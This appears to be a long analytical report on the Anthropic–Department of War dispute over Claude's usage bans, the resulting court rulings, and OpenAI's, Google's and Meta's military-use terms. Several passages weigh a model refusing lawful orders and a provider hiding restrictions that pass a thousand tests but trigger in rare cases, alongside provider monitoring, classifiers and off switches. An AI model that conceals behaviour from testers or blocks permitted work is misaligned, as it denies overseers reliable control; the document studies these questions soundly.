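The disagreement began in September 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow officials and contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the department's demand a standing rule for AI contracts.

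Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that its mistakes could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, he said existing law had not anticipated what AI could do. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people, far more than its staff could read, and a model could use them to reconstruct each person's movements.

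Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails were polite, and they exchanged draft contract language until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The question about an operation

A question that someone at Anthropic asked about a military operation also hurt relations with the department. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The court papers describe the incident but do not name the operation.

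According to Michael, an Anthropic executive, speaking to a company that supplies the department with operational software, questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. He wrote in an official memo that Anthropic's leaders had raised this during active military operations, even though Anthropic's terms clearly permitted the use. He took it as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in future.

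Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to how the department had used Claude on this occasion. The department doesn't dispute that he said so before it took any action against Anthropic.

In all of these accounts someone asked a question, but the accounts differ on what it meant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use. Michael's evidence is therefore weak, although a company that asks such a question during an operation can expect the customer to wonder why.

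Asking the integrator is often a provider's only way to learn what a military customer is doing. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a provider that reads about its model's use in a raid ought to ask. In this case, a government memo cited a single question as evidence that the provider was a security risk, so a cautious lawyer at another provider might now advise staff not to ask.

### The ultimatum and the designations

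Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

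Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

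The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said they were "very close". Later that day Anthropic received the notices designating it a threat to national security.

The department cancelled the $200 million agreement and ordered its staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they all remained in force. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

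### What Anthropic could see and stop

Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could neither see the department's prompts nor switch the model off. It added in its brief that it could not run any classifiers or other monitoring tools on the department's systems.

Anthropic also explained why it could not quietly alter the model later. An installed Claude model stays as it is, unlike a phone, which its maker can update overnight. To change the model, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new one. The department and the cloud company that hosts the model then test the new one with prompts that resemble real tasks and decide whether to install it.

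If an officer had connected Claude to a drone and let it choose and attack targets with no human involved, this would have broken the policy, but Anthropic would have received no alert. Unless the model refused, nothing Anthropic controlled would have stopped the attack. If the company had learned of the attack a month later, it could have complained, ended its agreements or declined to supply the next model, but the installed copy would have kept working.

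This evidence made it very hard to argue that Anthropic could sabotage an operation in progress. It also showed that the two bans gave little protection, because only the department could tell whether it was obeying them.

Anthropic could not watch for violations through its engineers or a usage classifier. Some of its staff had Top Secret clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle someone to read a particular system's logs. A tool was already scoring prompts for risk, but Anthropic never received the scores. The company only supplied the model and responded to the department's feedback. Monitoring would have been technically possible if the department had shared the scores or admitted an engineer, but it had not agreed to do either.

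### The argument over a veto

Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto". If he meant that Anthropic could stop an operation, he was wrong, and the government gradually abandoned the claim. On 17 March he declared under oath that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

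A more plausible version of the complaint is that a department that honours its contracts has to rule out a forbidden use or ask for permission, even if nobody monitors it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic says it never asked for any role in approving operations. Even in Michael's account, the call was a way for the department to do something otherwise banned. But a general would understandably hate having to phone a software company while missiles are in the air.

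The department's best argument was that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model. A provider decides much of what a model will and won't do before delivering it, and can do so again with every new version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, responded to the claim that "red line" restrictions could be hidden in the software. Dunbar said the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission and had no wish to second-guess military decisions.

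A provider can shape a model in this way, and Anthropic accepts in its brief that it influences its models' behavior before deployment. The department's tests might miss some hidden restrictions, because a model could pass a thousand ordinary tests and still refuse in a rare situation that nobody thought to try.

But every AI company has this power, including those that accept "all lawful uses". The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. It also said its worry would remain whatever its contract allowed, which suggests that signing would not have removed it. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the terms and then subverted the system, instead of arguing about them in public.

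This answers the charge of sabotage well, but it is less convincing against the milder concern that a company with strong public views about war may be more likely than its competitors to train those views into its models, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. The department could reasonably prefer another supplier for that reason, but the lawsuits were about whether it could do more than choose another supplier.

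### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The designation before her rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from a 2010 law and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin held that Congress had been concerned with hackers and other covert enemies. She wrote that a company does not become an adversary by stubbornly and openly insisting on a contract term.

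She also found serious problems with the procedure. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The statute required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, such as not renewing Anthropic's contracts, and there was no sign that he had. The government also admitted that no statute allowed him to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

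Lin also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. She didn't believe this, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years and nobody in the department had called them a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's public statement of 26 February was also its final refusal, and Hegseth could have been reacting to the refusal or to its publication. The language officials used is much better evidence. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason its risk level had risen.

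Lin also thought the government's other actions showed it did not really fear sabotage. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin's point is fair, although different agencies can disagree about the same supplier.

Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, which Anthropic had never disputed, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military.

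### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost its other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned the second designation, which Hegseth had made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

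| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a national security system, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage software or other technology the government buys, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
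| Other measures challenged | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Result | Anthropic won nearly every claim | The department won, 2–1 |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that the "continued integration" of Claude into its systems was a risk covered by the statute. The word "continued" matters because if the department kept using Claude, it would keep receiving new versions, each trained by Anthropic. A court that looked only at the installed model would have had to address the evidence that Anthropic couldn't interfere with it.

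The wording of the 2018 statute probably also made the government's case easier. It refers to "any person", which is much broader than "an adversary", and a provider that trains a model to refuse certain lawful orders could be said to "manipulate" it without being anyone's enemy. Anthropic argued that Congress nonetheless had hostile foreign powers in mind. The examples before Congress were the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had never before used § 4713 against a company.

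The judges also disagreed over how far to trust the Secretary. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case with its docket, reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of Hegseth's job and found that he had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution. Henderson's dissent concerned whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin had ruled for the company on the same issue under the older law.

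In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. But they said Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, so its defeat in September was not inevitable.

Hegseth had skipped the notice and the 30 days by declaring the matter urgent, which he explained in one sentence. Anthropic said the claim of urgency made no sense, since the department had known about the restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for another six months. The majority nevertheless upheld the immediate exclusion. Anthropic's objection has some merit, but an army can believe a tool is risky and still need time to replace it during a war. It is harder to see why the department couldn't have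 listened to the company's reply during those six months.

Because the rulings concern different statutes, Anthropic's win in California doesn't undo its loss in Washington. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. A contractor that builds tanks can still use Claude to run its payroll, because Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis. The 2018 law also set up a council that can recommend excluding a supplier from the whole federal government, so the remaining designation could still lead to a wider exclusion.

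The two courts disagree on the constitutional questions. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, but the D.C. Circuit majority found no constitutional violation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of Lin's earlier injunction while it waited for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which it does not have to follow.

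### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's.

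The court had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing. But a split panel and a conflicting ruling from another court both improve Anthropic's chances.

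### Who should decide

The government holds that elected officials, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

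This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. If the department accepted every supplier's own list of forbidden uses, an officer combining a dozen tools might first need to check each supplier's policy. A company could also change its list halfway through a war.

Anthropic's principle is that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and accepted that the department could buy from another supplier. Many people supported the company in court, including former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and several former service secretaries.

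The principle is easier to defend for weapons than for surveillance. A company that has tested its model usually knows more than the buyer about how often it makes mistakes. A helicopter maker can warn that its aircraft can't fly safely in ice without interfering in military command. But Anthropic objected to mass surveillance largely because the law is out of date. It may well be right, but Congress normally decides what the law should allow, and knowing how Claude works gives the company less authority on that question. Its technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, is closer to the helicopter maker's warning.

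In an ordinary market these principles don't conflict much, because the department can decide what to do and the company can decide what to sell. If they can't agree, they part. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, so it's difficult to see how one of them could have held a veto. The conflict is more serious if a supplier's model is already built into systems that troops depend on, because the department then needs months to replace it. That would justify a long notice period and assistance with the changeover, both of which Anthropic offered or accepted.

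### What a supplier can still refuse

A company may still decline to sell its model for uses it objects to, and neither court said otherwise. But for now, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on a limit risks losing its contract and being excluded by the department from every other contractor's military work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but contractors' own lawyers are worried too. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

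That advice could matter more than the designation. An integrator choosing between two similar models now has a good reason to avoid the one whose maker might quarrel with the customer. A smaller provider that depends on defence work might give up its limits before anyone threatens it.

The rulings also create a problem for a provider that takes enforcement seriously. The expiring licence key in the invented sale follows human rights guidance, but to the Department of War it would look much like the off switch that Michael feared. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit even though its best defence was that it had no such control, so a provider with a working key would have had a much weaker case.

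A provider could reduce the risk by presenting a limit as a fact about the product. It might state in the contract that it has not tested the model for choosing targets without human review, and give the error rates from related tests, instead of banning autonomous attacks. The department might ignore the warning, but it would find it harder to call a test result an attempt to run the war. The warning could also help the provider use the government contractor defence in a later lawsuit. This approach suits the ban on autonomous weapons much better than the ban on surveillance, because the main worry about surveillance may be a model that works perfectly.

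The timing of a refusal also matters. The department accepted Anthropic's two bans for more than a year, then demanded their removal once Claude was part of its classified systems. The D.C. Circuit majority focused on the risk of Claude's continued integration into those systems. A provider that refuses before its first military contract has no model in them, so the department would find it much harder to describe that provider as a supply chain risk.

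## The "any lawful use" contracts of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached a deal with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced he was excluding Anthropic. Google reached its own in April. Both companies say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without proper human control, which are roughly the uses Anthropic had refused to allow. But both accepted the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected, so their limits depend on the rest of each contract and on what their software can block.

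Hegseth had set out the department's position in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a Department of War (2026) memo of 9 January. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

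Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this second instruction can reasonably apply not only to contracts but also to the filters and refusals that companies build into their models. That seems right, because a model that refuses a lawful order limits what its user can do, even if the contract allows the use.

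Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as people intend. He ordered the creation of a board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. That power could affect OpenAI's contract, which relies partly on the department's own policies.

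### The civilian procurement clause

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, proposed similar language in March. The draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required sellers to let the government use their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the systems from refusing requests on the basis of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain the model.

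Suppose a benefits agency asked a model to rank claimants by how likely they were to commit fraud, and the provider's policy banned such scoring. Under the draft, the provider would apparently have had to switch off any filter that enforced the ban, but it could have left in place a refusal trained into the model.

GSA removed both terms in June after companies objected, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The revised draft limited the government's use of a model to the purposes and work defined in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this limit among the main protections contractors gained.

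The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", so it applies as policy while the agency goes through formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes many late changes but doesn't report that GSA restored the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. Civilian agencies therefore don't seem to have a counterpart to Hegseth's rule.

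The clause can still weaken a provider's acceptable-use policy. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Companies that provide support, security and similar services may see government data only as far as the contract requires, so a provider would need a good reason to read an agency's requests to look for policy breaches. Officials may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of EFF said she did not know exactly what that meant.

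### OpenAI's limits on weapons

OpenAI has published only excerpts from its military contract. The first excerpt permits the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight procedures, and the limits follow.

The department may not use the AI system to "independently direct" an autonomous weapon if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control of that weapon. No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The limit therefore rests mainly on department policy, particularly Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of such weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest essay by anonymous writers who consulted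 an expert in national security law, notes that the directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

The word "independently" narrows the limit further. If the model proposes a target and an officer approves it twenty seconds later, the department can say the officer directed the weapon. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how Israeli personnel spent less than a minute reviewing each target from an AI system called Lavender and regarded themselves as little more than a stamp of approval. OpenAI's published terms set no minimum for how carefully a person must check the model's work.

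OpenAI also says it prohibits high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. But the contract covers these decisions only if existing rules require a human to approve them. If no rule requires a person to approve security clearance decisions, for instance, neither does the contract.

A private company ordinarily has no right to enforce a Pentagon directive. Under these terms, however, if the department broke this directive while using OpenAI's model, it would also break its contract with OpenAI.

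### Surveillance and the March amendment

The original surveillance terms had a similar weakness. They required the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several intelligence laws and orders. They also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

The government has run very large surveillance programmes under those authorities. Laperruque cites its bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which went on for a decade under one provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Agencies can also buy data and have AI analyse it, as Amodei had warned. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says this could amount to mass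 surveillance without breaking any law.

OpenAI and the department amended their contract on 2 March, after a public backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had been "rushed". Under the amendment, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial data about Americans. This is a real improvement on the original published terms, which did not mention purchased data.

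The ban's scope depends on its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". They could mean that the department must avoid domestic surveillance as well as obey the law, or that the contract bans only the surveillance that the law already bans. Tillipman favours the second reading, because OpenAI's terms generally refer to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets for itself.

OpenAI has a good argument for the first reading. Courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect, and the words about commercial data would have very little effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance, because the government can already buy most of that data lawfully. But the department will decide what the words mean when an analyst wants to use the system, and a judge might consider the question years later, if ever.

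"Intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose an analyst buys phone-location records for a foreign border town and asks the model to reconstruct everyone's movements for a month. The data includes thousands of American visitors. The analyst knew it would include some Americans but was not searching for them, so the department could call the surveillance of them incidental. According to Laperruque, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one in a hundred users was American, the military acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

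The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching it afterwards. The amendment partly addresses this by covering the "use" of commercial data as well as "tracking" and "monitoring", but the published terms don't define those words. A more protective contract would define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results about Americans, or require an official to review such results before others could use them.

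OpenAI says the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the system without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, given the NSA's history of bulk surveillance. He asks what happens when NSA staff work in a joint task force, or when an intelligence agency asks another military office to run a search for it. The assurance OpenAI describes does not appear in the contract language it published.

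### Whether later changes in the rules count

A contract limit that refers to other rules may weaken when those rules change. OpenAI says this cannot happen here because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today".

The published wording only partly supports that claim. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The limit on directing weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date, and the opening permission refers only to "applicable law". According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had meant the law in force when it signed. The essay calls that reading highly unusual. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released by 2 March would stop the department from changing its policies.

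The unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may contain stronger language. If they don't, the problem could easily arise, because the department can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy.

### The safeguards outside the contract

OpenAI mainly argues that it does not have to rely on the department's promises. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around it, and can update its usage classifiers as it learns about new kinds of misuse. It says it has not given the department a version without safety training, and that its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI argues that these arrangements make its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's.

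If the system works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI is right about this. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a request, while a working classifier can stop a forbidden use before anyone is harmed. Tillipman thinks the safety software may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. Astral Codex Ten says the software is the only part of OpenAI's case that might work, but only if it can block some lawful uses. It also says OpenAI has revealed too little for outsiders to judge. A classifier also has to recognise the forbidden use, which is difficult if, for example, it is given a list of phone numbers that doesn't show whose they are.

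Cloud-only deployment is a weaker safeguard than OpenAI suggests. The company says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not allow. But as the essay points out, a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The restriction matters for a drone that has to keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio link, because that drone needs a model on board. It would not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a hundred drones before they take off.

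OpenAI describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but it does not say whether they read requests or can stop one. The national security expert consulted for the essay doubted that the department would give them a meaningful role in sensitive work. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions". An engineer who helps officers with the system might still notice a forbidden use and report it. That would be valuable, but it would depend on whether the engineer sits near the officers involved and whether secrecy rules let the engineer tell anyone at headquarters.

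### Google's terms

Google has not published its contract, so outsiders know about it mostly from The Information, which first reported the deal, and from officials. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A Pentagon official confirmed to the newspaper that the agreement includes the lawful-use language.

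Google's deal reportedly differs most from OpenAI's on safety software. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it decides for itself.

Google told the Washington Examiner that it was providing its commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms". It also said it remained committed to a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That commitment is much weaker than a contractual ban. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

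More than 600 Google employees had asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work altogether. They warned that harmful uses might otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their argument is strongest if the model runs on a network Google can't monitor. Google says it provides some access through its own infrastructure, but it doesn't say how much of the classified work this covers or what its staff can see.

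A request to adjust safety settings may be legitimate, but Google also learns something from it about what the department wants to do. For example, the department might ask Google to remove a filter that stops the model from identifying people in crowds. Google's knowledge of such a request could matter later if victims or prosecutors tried to show that the company had knowingly helped with a crime.

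Google's contractual position is nonetheless weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI can at least argue that its contract lets it refuse to remove a filter, whereas Google appears to have agreed to help the department remove one.

### The May agreements and the questions from Congress

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for work on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA. The agreements cover networks for secret information and the most highly classified work, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A department spokesperson said that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still finalising the details. The department did not announce when the models would be available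 or what it would pay.

A promise about safety filters would mean something different for each of these companies because they supply different things. OpenAI and Google train their own large models, while Oracle and Amazon mostly offer computers and software on which other companies' models can run. Reflection had not publicly released any model when it got its agreement, as Warren noted.

Michael said on the day of the announcement that it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible procurement, but it also reduces what any one of them can achieve by refusing. If OpenAI blocked a request, an officer might be able to send it to another company's model. Altman told employees that at least one company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

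OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but it is unclear whether the department did so. In a letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical, whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms were still those of February.

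Warren also asked in the letter whether the department uses AI to help select targets and how it checks the results. She asked whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought, and whether the agreements allow incidental surveillance. She gave the department until 20 July to answer.

Congress had learned very little by then. Warren, who had already written in March, said the department had disclosed only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. The department had instead pointed to how many employees were using AI. Warren strongly opposes the administration's policy, but her complaint about secrecy is credible because the department's own announcement left out most of the same details.

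Congress could replace some of these contract terms with law. Axios reported in the spring that outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence policy bill. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" to give people at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. Five seconds is a very low standard for deciding whether to kill someone, but OpenAI's published terms set no minimum.

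### Remedies after a breach

Suppose OpenAI discovers that a military office has been using its model for months to track American protesters. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract", but that answer fits an ordinary commercial contract better than a government one.

Under the main federal procurement rules, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it typically gets money, perhaps years later. The government can also order certain changes to the contract or end it for its own convenience. In the example, the surveillance harmed the protesters, who have no rights under the contract. It is hard to see what OpenAI would claim, because the surveillance cost the company nothing.

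The department also buys technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those procurement rules. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was one of these. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them, so the company has only the rights it negotiated, which could range from almost none to a right to suspend service as soon as it finds a serious breach. OpenAI has not said which kind of agreement it signed, and Tillipman argues that outsiders need to know this to tell whether OpenAI's limits are enforceable.

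A provider that sells only through an integrator may have no contract with the military to terminate. Termination also withdraws the model from everyone, including staff who only used it to translate documents, and it comes after the forbidden use has happened. The government may not accept termination either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI runs its own cloud deployment and may be physically able to switch the model off, but it could face the same response.

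So far, publicity has changed OpenAI's terms more visibly than any formal remedy has. Because OpenAI had published some of its contract terms, critics could see that they did not address purchased data, and got an amendment within days. But Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the court's decision against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the department.

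### When the software blocks a lawful request

Tillipman asks which term prevails if OpenAI's safety software blocks something the contract allows. This could happen when the analyst searches the phone records from the border town. The department's lawyers might decide that the search is lawful and that any surveillance of Americans is incidental, but OpenAI's classifier might detect many American phone numbers and block the search.

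The department could cite its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its full discretion over the safety software. Outsiders cannot compare the two terms because OpenAI has not published the contract language that gives it this discretion. The company has said it is unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, but Hegseth's January memo suggests that the department would expect the search to go ahead. Under Google's reported terms, the department could ask Google to change the filter.

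GSA's abandoned draft plainly barred refusals based on a company's own policies, which shows how the government can settle the question. The Department of War could demand the same wording when OpenAI's contract comes up for renewal. OpenAI would then face roughly the same choice Anthropic did, and OpenAI's model would already be built into military work.

It is odd that the department accepted OpenAI's arrangement. Michael said he feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, which Anthropic had no technical means of doing. OpenAI advertises classifiers that it controls and can update, which could interrupt an operation. In March, Laperruque asked how the restrictions the department had just rejected could have become acceptable with stronger tools to enforce them.

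Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's contract lets the government interpret the limits, while Anthropic wanted bans that it could interpret and enforce itself. This fits the published wording well and suggests that the department expects the software to block only what department lawyers already consider unlawful. Altman seemed to expect more friction, telling employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

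That would make OpenAI's control depend on having a better model than its competitors, a lead that may not last. The department planned to set up a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, where they could discuss such conflicts before one happens during an operation. There is still no public account of OpenAI's software blocking a military request, or of the department asking Google to loosen a filter, so outsiders can't tell how either company would respond.

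## Meta's Llama and military use of downloadable models

A company that publishes its model's weights can restrict the model's use only through a licence, whereas OpenAI and Google can still argue with the Department of War about a filter. Meta used its licence to forbid all military use of its Llama models, and later made exceptions for militaries it approved.

### The ban and the Chinese chatbot

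Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* banned activities that risk death or bodily harm, and its examples began with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries". Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (1 November 2024) reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a tool on Llama despite the ban.

Six researchers had described the tool, called ChatBIT, in a paper that June. According to The Japan Times (2024), they came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They started with a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues. They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions.

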